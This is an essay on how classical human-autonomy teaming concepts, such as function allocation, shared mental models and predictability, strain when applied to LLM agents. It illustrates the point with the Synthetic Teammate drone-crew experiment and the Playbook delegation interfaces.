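# Why classical human-autonomy teaming frameworks strain under open-ended stochastic agents

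## What human-autonomy teaming means and what it takes for granted

Human-autonomy teaming (HAT) is a branch of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It covers teams in which at least one member is an autonomous agent, meaning a computer system that has its own role and works with people toward a shared goal, with each depending on the other. One example is a drone crew in which software does the pilot's job. Researchers in aviation and spaceflight were already discussing such teams in the 1990s, but the name only became common in the second half of the 2010s.

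The machines these researchers had in mind flew aircraft, planned convoy routes or picked out targets. Each had a known job, and its designers knew roughly what it could do. By contrast, agents built on large language models (LLMs, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) write software, search the web and answer customers, choosing their own steps along the way. Organisations now give them roles that the earlier researchers would have given to a teammate, so it matters whether the older research still applies. That depends on the assumptions behind its concepts, which the researchers often left unstated.

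### A teammate or a tool

By 2020 people were using the new term "human-autonomy teaming", and several near-synonyms, for almost any work with an intelligent machine. O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* presents the review that he and his colleagues undertook to "draw a line in the sand". They define a human-autonomy team as one or more people and one or more autonomous agents who depend on each other in both their activities and their results, and who work towards a common goal. The team must also recognise each member, human or machine, as having a distinct role. Seventy-six empirical studies met the criteria.

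The definition rests on recognition, which is hard to look up in a published experiment, so the reviewers had to select much of their evidence by other signs. They used a ten-level scale of automation that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had published in 2000. Level 1 is manual control. At levels 2 to 4 the machine offers options or narrows them down. At level 5 it proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. From level 7 upward it acts without asking, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The reviewers put the border between tool and teammate at level 5. O'Neill acknowledges the weakness of this practical cut, which is that the studies did not always make clear whether the people in them saw the machine as a team member.

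That evidence also comes from a narrow setting. All 76 studies are laboratory simulations, mostly with student teams formed for the study. Fifty-seven simulate military or emergency work, and 45 pair one person with one agent. In some, the "agent" was a hidden experimenter who typed or spoke the machine's lines. Seventy studies measured performance, but only six measured whether the members shared an understanding of the work. All-human teams usually beat mixed ones. More autonomy tended to improve results, but in 11 of the 15 studies that varied autonomy, "more autonomous" meant only that the agent did more of the tasks. These limits don't discredit a young field, but they do mean that the findings describe short encounters with a machine whose job the experimenter had fixed.

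Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use the psychology of the person to distinguish automation from autonomy. Their example is a pilot who trusts an autopilot with his life but would recoil from a dangerous mission with a drone as his wingman. His life depends on sophisticated software in both cases, but the autopilot does one rigid thing that he sets himself and can easily check, whereas the drone has to help him in situations that are new to both of them. On this view, automation does a narrow job under conditions that its designer laid down, while autonomy has some authority to direct itself, adapts and learns, and may cope with situations for which nobody designed it.

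According to Lyons and colleagues, a team with such a machine needs five things. The machine must have agency (the capability and authority to act), communicate, make its intentions understood, and share mental models with the people, and the machine and the people must depend on each other. Looking human is a separate matter. Paro, a robotic baby seal that keeps patients company, draws strong social responses with almost no autonomy, while a warehouse cart that chooses its own goals and routes may be highly autonomous without having a social relationship with anyone.

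*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a report from the US National Academies, does not count a soldier's gun, helmet or map as team members, however heavily the soldier relies on them, because they bring no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the team metaphor even for capable AI. He thinks it will mislead and disappoint users, and he prefers words such as "supertools" that leave the human plainly in charge. The report responds that calling a person and an AI system a team does not make them equal in ability, responsibility or authority. Rescue teams, for example, include dogs, which are not expected to search the way people do.

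*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* uses a stricter definition, reserving "teaming" for maximally interdependent collaboration with an element of social bonding. Few machines would meet it, and *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming across several fields, contains evidence that people tend to see AI as a subordinate. However, Lyons and colleagues report that when workers were asked about the "intelligent" technologies in their own jobs, about a third called them teammates. The committee's functional reading is probably the most useful for judging a new kind of machine, because an observer can check what each party must do, know and contribute without first settling how anyone feels about it.

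### The working concepts

*Function allocation* is deciding who does what. When two people cook dinner together, one might chop while the other minds the stove. In human-autonomy teaming (HAT), the work is divided between people and machines. The practice goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better. Roboticists still ask which functions to give the robot, which to leave with the human, and how to shift them as the task changes.

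*Interdependence* concerns what the cooks need, or could use, from each other. The sauce cannot start until someone has chopped the onions, so that dependence is required. If the cook with the knife notices that the pan is smoking and calls out, that dependence is opportunistic, because dinner might have survived without the call. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage both kinds of dependence. It begins with capacity, which is all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot that can find and open the fridge still lacks the capacity to fetch a drink if its battery is nearly flat.

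A partner can fill such a gap, but doing so creates a new need. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog supplies navigation, but the person now has to control where it leads. Each remedy can create further dependences, which is one reason they doubt that assigning tasks is enough to design a team.

Three properties of a partner make interdependence manageable, and IHMC (2017), the Florida research institute where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, presents them as the requirements that interdependence imposes on a design:

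- *Observability* is being able to see what the partner is doing, which is easy in an open kitchen and hard through a closed door.
- *Predictability* is being able to anticipate what the partner will do. If she always drains the pasta when the timer rings, he can have the sauce ready.
- *Directability* is being able to redirect the partner: he asks her to turn the heat down, and the heat goes down.

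These can come apart. A cook may work in full view and still do baffling things, or behave quite predictably and ignore every request.

A *shared mental model* is a compatible understanding of the work among the people or machines who do it. Lyons and colleagues divide its contents into the equipment, the task, the members with their strengths and weaknesses, and how the members have to interact. For example, two cooks might both know that the oven runs hot, that the dish is lasagne, that one of them is slow with a knife, and that whoever has a free hand washes up. Their models need only be compatible, since requiring each cook to know everything the other knows would remove much of the benefit of having two. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* records a deeper doubt about applying the idea to large, scattered teams, whose members each see only part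 of the situation. On this view, a team's thinking lies mainly in how its members interact, and much less in the knowledge they share.

*Situation awareness* is a person's understanding of what is happening at the moment, such as the state of a pan on the stove. The standard model, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. A cook smells something (perception), realises that the pan has run dry (comprehension), and foresees that the sauce will burn before the pasta is done (projection). *Team situation awareness* exists when the members' perception, understanding and anticipation are compatible, so that the other cook reaches for water without needing an explanation. A person may perceive everything on a machine's display and still fail at projection, because that requires some idea of what the machine will do next.

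### What joint activity demands of a machine

In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich asked what it would take to make automation a "team player", and listed ten challenges. Starting from how people work together, they argued that joint activity has four basic requirements. The participants must enter into a Basic Compact, an often tacit agreement to work together, to relax their own short-term goals where the shared ones require it, and to repair misunderstandings when they notice them. They must also be mutually predictable, be mutually directable, and maintain common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that allow each to understand the other's signals. Road traffic depends on such a compact. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to signal to others that he is no longer driving as they would expect.

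The ten challenges carry these requirements over to machines. Besides being predictable and directable, a machine should:

- keep to the compact, and signal when it cannot or will not go on
- model what its partners intend and how they are getting on
- make its own status and intentions obvious
- interpret its partners' signals
- negotiate goals
- plan in a way that leaves room for give and take
- help to direct attention to what matters
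- hold down the cost of coordinating

Klein and colleagues had real failures in mind. Flight management computers had left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation can also silently compensate for ice on a wing until it nears the limit of its authority, leaving the crew to take over late and unprepared. These pilots needed to see the trouble earlier, and a machine with better intentions would not have helped them.

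In this account, the agent and its teammates should anticipate each other. The 2004 paper already warns that adaptive machines may become harder to predict, and the National Academies likewise warn that making automation more adaptable risks making its behaviour less predictable. Klein and colleagues add that people readily hand tasks to simple deterministic mechanisms but hesitate to hand them to complex agents. The more a system adapts to its operator's style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in return, because the system keeps changing.

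Their remedy was partly to use policies, which are explicit limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change while the agent runs, without editing its code. A policy makes the agent predictable, at least in the actions the policy covers. They expected little of agents' ability to understand language, and thought agents might one day join a team the way a young child or a novice does, with a brittle and literal-minded grasp of what others tell them.

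### How an LLM agent works

The core of an LLM agent is a model that takes in a text and computes a score for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Write *z*ᵢ for the score of token *i*, and *T* for the "temperature", a setting that controls how adventurous the choice is. The probability of token *i* is then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Suppose the only two possible tokens are "search", with a score of 2, and "delete", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the program draws "search" about 88 times in 100 and "delete" about 12 times. At 0.5, it draws them roughly 98 times and 2 times. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always draws the top-scoring token, although small numerical differences on shared servers can occasionally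 change which token that is.

A model alone only produces text. To make an agent of it, a developer wraps it in a loop:

1. A program sends the model the user's instruction, a description of the available tools, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or open a web page.
3. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again.

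An office worker might type, "Find out why the March invoices are missing and fix it." The agent might then search a folder, read a log file, write and run a short script, and e-mail the accounts department. Nobody planned that sequence beforehand. The agent may have only a few tools, but a single tool that accepts any command lets it do nearly everything the computer can do, so an inventory of its *action space* (the set of actions it is able to take) would be of little use. Small differences also compound. One different token near the start may lead the agent to another log file, which changes the record and, with it, every later choice. The same request can therefore take different routes on different days, and researchers can measure how much those routes differ.

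The instruction comes in ordinary language, with no menu of valid commands. The older expectations are most outdated here. Around 2014, the National Academies quoted a 68 percent speech recognition error rate for one public dialogue system outside the laboratory. An LLM agent that reads typed requests seldom gets the words wrong, but it is harder to determine what a loose request permits. For example, "Fix it" does not specify whether the agent may write to the accounts department.

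Finally, an organisation often rents the model inside its agent over the internet from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which releases new versions and retires old ones on its own schedule. The model that chooses the agent's actions may therefore change while the loop, the tools and the written instructions stay the same. An organisation can avoid this by running an openly published model on its own machines, if it is willing to forgo newer ones.

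Such an agent can easily meet the definition of a teammate. It sits at level 5 of the ten-level scale if it asks for approval before each command, and at level 7 or above if its user lets it run without asking. It meets O'Neill's criteria if it has a role that the other team members recognise and work that depends on theirs. Any trouble the classical frameworks have with LLM agents must therefore come from what their concepts presuppose about the machine and its work.

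### Four assumptions

Four assumptions matter most. They are often implicit, and some of the field's best-known authors disputed at least one of them, so it is fairer to call them working habits than doctrine.

*The work domain is bounded.* A work domain consists of the objects, purposes and constraints of a job, whoever does it. Human-autonomy teaming assumes that people can define the domain's limits before the work begins. Lyons and colleagues come close to stating this. They argue that a human-autonomy team takes its larger objectives from its parent organisation, which restricts the inquiry to relevant tasks and "eliminates the need for discussing the concept of general artificial intelligence". Yet they also hold that such teams may be most necessary in open-ended missions, where nobody can specify all the parameters in advance. The two claims are compatible if the unpredictable events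 occur within a familiar domain. For example, an ambush may come from anywhere, but the job is still to get a convoy down a road. The domain of an agent with a command line and a web browser has no comparable limits.

*The functions can be listed and assigned.* Human-autonomy teaming assumes that designers can break the work into functions and give each one to a person or a machine. The ten-level scale relies on this assumption because it describes how far a machine takes over a *given* task, and the requirement of a distinct role suggests it too. Methods that reassign functions during the work let the assignments change, but they still need functions to reassign. Johnson and colleagues had already rejected allocation as a sufficient basis for teamwork in 2014, so the objection to fixed lists predates LLM agents. The difference with an LLM agent is that it draws up part of the list itself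 during the job.

*People can anticipate the machine's behaviour.* The National Academies' committee did not expect human-AI teams to outperform people or machines working alone unless the people could understand and predict the AI system. The older literature also describes machines that were hard to anticipate, so sampling alone does not explain why LLM agents strain this assumption. Lyons and colleagues call machines "deterministic, algorithmic entities", but they also describe agents that learned by trial and error and behaved in ways that people found alien. One agent playing Pac-Man passed up nearby food and moved toward a hostile ghost. Others, flying spacecraft in a laboratory game, learned to spin as they flew.

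A random machine can be quite predictable in the aggregate, even though some deterministic ones are baffling. The spinning spacecraft's human partner could not have explained the spin and did not need to, because the spin did not interfere with shooting at the target. It matters to a team which features of a partner's behavior the others can anticipate well enough to plan around, and whether the partner uses sampling does not by itself determine which those are.

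*The partner stays the same.* Klein and colleagues observed that members of skilled teams become predictable to each other through long experience together, as they develop their own coordination habits. Organisations with high turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the lack of shared experience. Either way, what someone learned about a partner last month has to hold this month. An adaptive machine may drift, and its operator may notice. But a supplier can replace the model behind an LLM agent overnight without changing the agent's name, tools or chat window.

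This assumption is the hardest of the four to notice, because the experiments could hardly have exposed it. A team of students that meets for a few hours is unlikely to see its agent upgraded. O'Neill complains that researchers almost never study how trust, workload or shared understanding change over time. The National Academies' committee saw this gap and asked for research on how human-AI teams' performance changes over work sessions, shifts and software updates.

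## The synthetic teammate: a software pilot in a fixed mission

The Synthetic Teammate Project satisfied all four assumptions about as fully as a working system could. The US Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a program to pilot a simulated drone, and researchers led by Nancy Cooke put it in a crew with two humans, a navigator and a photographer. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the project and its experiments at length. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the journal article on the main experiment.

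The project makes a good baseline because its mission and work domain were tightly bounded. An open-ended job therefore cannot explain any trouble the crews had with their software pilot.

### Three jobs in a fixed order

The crew must photograph ground targets. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about any speed or altitude limits at each waypoint. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer operates the camera and needs the aircraft at a suitable altitude and airspeed to get a usable picture. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and normally has 11 or 12 targets. The three communicate only by typed message. Cooke's laboratory switched from an intercom to text partly because the software pilot could handle text better than speech.

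None of them can get a photograph alone. At each target the navigator gives the pilot the details of the waypoint (information), the pilot and the photographer settle the altitude and airspeed (negotiation), and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture was good (feedback). Cooke and colleagues treat this order as optimal, although crews can vary the timing within it. They also turn the timing into a coordination score. If *I*, *N* and *F* are the moments at which information, negotiation and feedback occur for one target, then

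κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Suppose the navigator sends the details at 100 seconds, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude at 160, and the photographer confirms the picture at 220. The score is 120/60, or 2. If the navigator's message had arrived at 190, the score would be 30/60, or 0.5. Any score below 1 means the pilot and photographer negotiated before the navigator had told them about the target. The researchers care less about single scores than about how the score changes from target to target.

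This interest in timing comes from interactive team cognition, a theory that Cooke and her collaborators developed from their drone studies. Cooke says in ASU News' *This ASU professor worked with AI before it was cool* (2026) that she does not think teammates need the same knowledge to be a good team. In the talk *Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?*, Cooke (2019) lists the theory's three assumptions: team cognition is an activity rather than a property of the team, it cannot be separated from its context, and researchers should study it by measuring the team as a whole.

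One of her group's earlier experiments supports the theory. Thirty-nine three-person crews trained together and returned after a break of 3 to 5 weeks or 10 to 13 weeks, some with their old partners and some with new ones. Performance dropped in every group except the intact crews after the short break. But the crews with new partners worked together better than before the break, while the intact crews did not. Nobody's knowledge had changed, so this improvement is hard to explain if shared knowledge is what makes a crew coordinate well.

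The theory also led Cooke and colleagues to expect that a software pilot would do better on its own than as a team member. They thought it would ask for and offer information at the wrong moments, give its partners little backup, and fail to adjust to differences between them.

### How the software pilot worked

The Air Force team built the pilot in ACT-R, a theory of human thinking that runs as a computer program. An ACT-R model has a store of facts and a set of if-then rules. For example, if the navigator has named a waypoint but not the one after it, a rule might make the pilot ask for the next one. The finished pilot had about 2,400 rules and a 58,000-word lexicon, which made it one of the largest cognitive models anyone had built. One component interpreted incoming messages, another composed outgoing ones, and a third flew the aircraft. A fourth kept a record of the current situation,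 which the other three used and updated.

The developers wanted the pilot to have human limits as well as skills, because the Air Force hoped to use it in team training. According to Franz's *Synthetic Teammate*, a project description written before the main experiment, trainees would benefit less from a partner without those limits.

In principle, an engineer could read every rule in this program and list everything it was able to do, but nobody can make such a list for an LLM agent with a command line. The program could steer, climb, change speed and send a few kinds of message about waypoints.

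Before the pilot worked with people, it flew 120 test runs with simple programs that sent the navigator's and photographer's messages. It averaged 889 points in these runs. Human novices in the same role averaged about 765 in the later experiment.

### Thirty crews

The main experiment split 30 crews evenly across three conditions. In the first, the software was the pilot. In the second, the pilot was a novice, like the other two crew members. In the third, an experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Every crew flew five 40-minute missions in a single seven-hour session.

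Crews began each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for alarms, warnings, missed targets and a slow rate of good photographs. The pilot's score also started at 1,000 and dropped for alarms, warnings, straying off course and visiting waypoints in the wrong order. Target efficiency reflected how long the crew spent at a target before getting a good picture. Observers rated team process from 1 to 5, based on whether the right people had exchanged the right information clearly and in time.

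| Average score | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 293.1 | 248.6 | 397.6 |
| Pilot performance | 607.8 | 764.6 | 853.6 |
| Target efficiency | 820.1 | 866.2 | 939.2 |
| Team process (1–5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Crews with the software pilot had a higher average mission score than all-novice crews, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten crews per condition, the experiment could not tell the two groups apart, which is weaker than showing that they were equal. Crews with an experienced pilot scored well above both groups and were the only ones to improve over the missions. Crews with the software pilot got worse between the first mission and the last.

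The other rows show that the software was a worse pilot than the novices and that its crews took longer to get their pictures. Yet those crews scored no lower overall than crews with a novice pilot. Cooke and colleagues attribute the delay to how the crews exchanged information. They distinguish *pushing* information (volunteering it) from *pulling* it (asking for it). Good crews push more and pull less as they gain experience. Crews with a novice pilot made 14.2 inquiries about each other's status in the first mission and 7.4 in the fifth. With an experienced pilot, the number fell from 17.9 to 12.7. With the software pilot, it barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.8.

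The researchers read the flat line as a sign that these crews never developed the unspoken coordination that lets people stop asking. That is plausible, but the software crews started with so few inquiries that the number had little room to fall. The status updates are better evidence. Software crews volunteered an average of 14.9, compared with 19.3 for novice crews and 25.5 for crews with an experienced pilot. Software crews also had to repeat requests most often.

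A message log that Cooke showed in 2019 illustrates this. The navigator announced a target and its altitude limits. Forty seconds later, the software asked which waypoint came after it. The navigator next sent the speed limits for the current target, more than a minute later, and took another minute to answer the question. The question was reasonable and the English was fine, but the software asked it while the navigator still had something more urgent to send. Cooke summarized the software's weakness as a "failure to anticipate".

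The experiment also complicates the classical demand for predictability. Crews with the software pilot had the steadiest coordination of the three groups and the most regular pattern of messages. During a mission the experimenters introduced "roadblocks", such as a new target that the crew had to fit into its route. According to *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, when conditions changed, crews with the software pilot reorganised their communication, their use of the controls and the aircraft's behaviour less than crews with an experienced pilot did, and they overcame fewer roadblocks. The novice crews overcame about as few, although their coordination was the least regular. Teammates need to be able to anticipate the pilot, but the crew also needs to change how it coordinates in response to events.

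### From 889 points to 608

The program averaged 889 points with scripted partners but only 608 with people, nearly a third less. Its scores with people varied about three times as much as the novice pilots' scores. Its average also fell between the first and fourth missions, while the novices' average rose.

The drop is too large to dismiss, although this was not a controlled comparison because the test runs and the experiment differed in more than the partners. The developers knew what their scripted partners would send and when, whereas the students might send the same facts late, in pieces or in an unexpected order. A pilot that does well only when its partners behave as its designers expected has been built for only part of the job.

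The gap is more striking because the researchers had already narrowed what the students could say. The developers had earlier planned to expose the pilot to the full range of ways people write to each other, and Franz calls handling that variety crucial to a functional system. For the experiment, Cooke and colleagues instead gave the students a template. In instructions reproduced in an appendix to their report, they told navigators to send five short sentences for each waypoint, giving its name, type, airspeed limits, altitude limits and effective radius, all in a single message. Otherwise a note from the photographer might arrive in the middle, and the pilot might apply the photographer's altitude to the wrong waypoint.

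Photographers also received sample sentences, such as "Raise altitude above 3000 for H-area." The instructions warned both roles against shorthand, because "A" could mean altitude or airspeed and "R" could mean radius or restriction. They also told participants to write as if their partners might not be native speakers of English. The report lists handling misspelled input among the program's strengths, but the appendix advises against typing "haere" for H-area because the pilot would probably fail to recognise it.

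The template was a sensible choice for an experiment about coordination. Cooke and colleagues say they could have spent longer on language comprehension but wanted to get to the deeper questions about teams. However, the template closed the last open part of the work domain. The roles, controls, scoring and route of communication were already fixed, and the surprises came in known types. A new target, for example, was still a waypoint with a name and some limits. Klein and colleagues had asked machines to become predictable to people, but in this experiment people also had to become predictable to the machine.

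### A closed domain did not prevent strange failures

The rule-based pilot was not reliable even within its narrow job, which makes the contrast with LLM agents less sharp. In four of the software crews' 50 missions (8 percent), it stopped interacting with its partners, even when they wrote clear messages in the recommended form and at the right time.

Cooke and colleagues attribute the silences to technical difficulties. They treated the four mission scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates before comparing the conditions. This is a defensible way to study how a working synthetic pilot affects a crew, but it means the parity result does not count the silent missions as failures. An organisation deciding whether to use the pilot would want them counted that way.

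The silences alone probably do not explain the drop from 889 to 608. Even if the 608 included all four silent missions and the pilot had scored zero in each, its average over the remaining 46 would have been about 661, still more than 100 points below the novices.

When the software pilot went silent, the two people in the crew also could not tell from the chat window whether it was busy, waiting for information or broken. An engineer could inspect the program's 2,400 rules, but that did not help the people working with it see what it was doing.

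Practice does not necessarily help crews handle a software teammate's failures. In a later study that Cooke presented in 2019, an experimenter imitated the software pilot and failed on purpose at set moments. Crews overcame 65 percent of display failures and 64 percent of cases in which the "software" failed to understand something. Over ten missions they got better at dealing with the display failures but worse at dealing with the pilot's, and their trust in the pilot declined. Classical teams therefore already had a partner whose lapses they did not learn to manage, although LLM agents vary in more ways and can lapse in many more actions.

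### What fluent language repairs

An LLM agent acting as pilot would make most of the template unnecessary. It could usually work out what "haere" meant, combine details from three separate messages, and understand a navigator who wrote in fragments. This would remove a burden from the human members, who could write however came naturally under time pressure.

It would not remove every ambiguity, though. The appendix also warns against the message "A>3000", which doesn't make clear whether "A" means altitude and doesn't name the waypoint the limit applies to. A language model can often guess correctly from the earlier messages. When it guesses wrong, its reply may be just as fluent, so the photographer has little reason to suspect a mistake. The old pilot's partners were at least told in their written instructions that it might misunderstand them.

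Some developers use language models' fluency while keeping the domain closed. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept system for missions with several drones. The operator types a request in ordinary language, and a language model converts it, under human supervision, into a structured command for existing autopilot software. Operators can phrase requests however they like, and the aircraft still receives commands in a form that engineers defined.

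Crase and colleagues, in *AI Large Language Models for control of Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, took the opposite approach. In a flight simulator, they let language models write code to control a drone and run it directly in a terminal. Early models often called functions that did not exist, but newer ones produced working code more reliably, and the researchers suggest that the intermediate layer of fixed commands may no longer be needed. If so, the drone's action space becomes whatever the model can program. Both systems understand ordinary English, but a teammate has to anticipate a far wider range of actions from the second. How open-ended the agent's job is depends largely on what its developers connect the language model to.

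### What it leaves unrepaired

How people regard an agent may also depend on how well it talks and how it is labeled. *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment on labeling, in which 778 participants worked with a commercial LLM in real time on an interdependent task. The model was presented to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. The teammate label increased trust and made people's sentiment in the conversation more positive. Participants' earlier experience with AI also predicted how they saw the model.

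The drone researchers had run a similar test without any AI. In all 20 crews the pilot was a person in another room, but half the crews believed it was a computer. An early report, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), observed that people tended to ignore the supposed computer and write to it tersely. But in the full results, Cooke and colleagues found no reliable difference in the number of messages, and people who thought they had a synthetic pilot liked it more. They also gave it more suggestions (696 against 511 in total), though the statistical support for that difference was weak.

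Telling participants that the pilot was synthetic made no detectable difference to the mission score. But 90 percent of those told this later said, in answer to a leading question, that they had suspected the pilot was human. Even so, the two experiments together give little reason to treat trust or liking as a sign that a team coordinates well.

LLMs have done well in other kinds of joint work. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, found that individuals using AI on product development problems matched the performance of two-person teams without it. But the person could decide when to consult the AI and what to do with its answer. In the drone task, information is useless if it arrives after the aircraft has passed the target.

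*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) includes a small simulation that comes closer to the drone pilot's difficulty. Pairs of agents had up to 15 steps to complete a coordination task. Some agents used an LLM to plan, and others had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Two trial-and-error agents succeeded in all ten attempts, averaging five steps. Two LLM agents succeeded in six of ten, averaging 12 steps. A mixed pair failed all ten attempts. Ten attempts per pairing is very few, and no people took part. But the pattern resembles the fall from 889 to 608, in that an agent's success with one kind of partner poorly predicted its success with another.

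Fluent language helps least with the timing of the pilot's messages. In an ordinary chat, the model produces text only when someone sends it a message. To make an LLM agent volunteer a warning, a developer has to run the model at intervals, or whenever something changes, and have it judge whether its partners need the information now. The agent interrupts the crew if it speaks too often, but if it waits for a question, the crew has to go back to pulling information from it.

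Some of this may be easy to teach. The best pilots in Cooke's experiment followed a script that prompted their partners for information at each target, and a developer could put such a script in an LLM agent's instructions. It would work best in a mission like this one, where someone already knows the three steps required at every target and their proper order. A direct test would put an LLM agent in the same simulator with two people, without the template, and measure target efficiency, unprompted updates and the mission score. It should also count the missions in which the agent goes silent.

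## Giving orders: named plays and natural-language requests

The students who worked with the synthetic pilot had to write to it in a template. Christopher Miller and his colleagues addressed the same difficulty by reducing how much an operator has to tell the machine. Their approach, called Playbook, borrows from team sports, where a coach calls out the name of a play and the whole team starts to move because everyone learned it in training. In their interfaces for supervising unmanned vehicles, a play is a named, predefined plan that an operator calls and adjusts instead of commanding each action.

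Miller and Parasuraman made the general case for delegating to machines in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They preferred "adaptable" automation, where the person decides how much to hand over, to "adaptive" automation, where the machine adjusts that itself. People already delegate flexibly to each other. A manager can give one employee a goal and another a list of steps, and can change her mind about either. For a machine to take orders like this, they argue, it has to share a hierarchical task model with its supervisor, a tree that breaks each large task into smaller ones.

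### Calling a play

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft from the ground. An operator would use it like this:

1. *Name the play.* When the program starts, it offers three: interdiction, airfield denial and suppression of enemy air defences. The operator picks "Airfield Denial".
2. *Fill in the parameters.* This play needs a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which the operator usually marks on a map. He can also choose the aircraft or leave that to the software.
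3. *Add detail, if he wants to.* The task model already specifies that airfield denial consists of flying in, attacking and flying out. If the operator opens the first of these, he can choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, or limit the altitude at take-off. He can go on down the tree until he reaches behaviours that the aircraft's own control software can execute.
4. *Press "Finish Plan".* A planning program works out everything he left open. If it cannot, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board, it reports that the plan is infeasible.
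5. *Look at the result.* The plan appears on the screen, where he can change its tasks and constraints. He can also call up a timeline of what each aircraft will do.

In the extreme case, five selections produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, can specify much more using the same terms.

### Why a short name is enough

The order can be short because the designers settled most of its details in advance. The tree has only three plays at the top, so an operator can learn what each one involves. The operator and the planner use the same tree to give and interpret the order, so they share a mental model of the task, though a narrow one. If the finished plan surprises the operator, he can find the branch where it differs from what he intended.

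A play still leaves a lot open. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the example of the "Hail Mary" from American football, in which several players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. There are endlessly many ways to do this, because the players can vary their routes and the quarterback can vary his target and timing. But a running play is not a Hail Mary, even if it gains plenty of ground. The captain therefore cannot foresee every movement, but he knows what kind to expect and will notice at once if someone does something else. Miller treats delegation as a contract on these terms, in which the supervisor does not blame a subordinate who stays within the limits he was given.

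Much of the contract is unspoken. No captain tells his team not to shoot the opposing players, even though that might clear a path downfield. Miller calls the rules, conventions and priorities behind an instruction the "backplane". Human subordinates already know most of it. The machines of 2014 had a few pieces of it, such as a drone's built-in rule to fly to a set point when it loses its control signal, and Miller described giving machines common sense as a "nearly eternal challenge". A play library works around the problem by limiting the machine to tasks that engineers have already thought through.

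That takes work, and it limits the operator to what the engineers thought of. In the combat aircraft prototype, the operator could not define a new top-level play, although the design allowed for it in principle.

### How well plays work

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) describes tests of a simple version of Playbook in a game called RoboFlag. Each participant supervised up to eight simulated robots and tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the experiment, participants could call plays, steer robots by hand from point to point, or do both.

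In the first of three experiments, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants could not tell beforehand whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, though their workload was slightly higher. Plays were more useful alongside manual control than in place of it because operators could fall back on manual control when no play in the library fit.

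The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or to several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight. This is awkward because plays are supposed to help most when one person has too many machines to command individually. One possible explanation is that choosing how to give an order also takes attention, and a person with eight robots has none left for it.

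The US Air Force later built plays into a control station called IMPACT. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that it supported effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. IMPACT also included software that assigned vehicles, planned their routes and recommended courses of action, so the number of vehicles managed does not by itself contradict the RoboFlag result.

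NASA researchers Brandt, Lachter and colleagues brought the idea to civil aviation in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. They built a ground station from which one person watches up to 30 airliners and helps their crews when something goes wrong. The operator has 13 plays for events such as a medical emergency. Calling one starts a planner that ranks possible landing airports by fuel, weather, terrain, distance and other factors, using weights preset for that play.

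In their example, the operator calls the Medical Emergency play, which gives extra weight to arrival time and to how close the airport is to a hospital. The planner ranks Cheyenne first because its airport is three nautical miles from a trauma centre. Denver's airport is nearer to the aircraft but farther from trauma care. An operator who thinks landing quickly matters more can change the weights and run the query again. A checklist on the screen shows the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue, so the operator can see the function allocation for that one event.

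Four airline dispatchers and two pilots tried the station. After about three and a half hours of training, each worked through two 50-minute scenarios with roughly six diversions each. In one scenario they had the full set of teaming features. In the other they still called plays and received ranked airports, but they used a paper checklist and could neither see nor change the weights. The comparison therefore measures the value of being able to see and change what a play contains, not the value of plays themselves.

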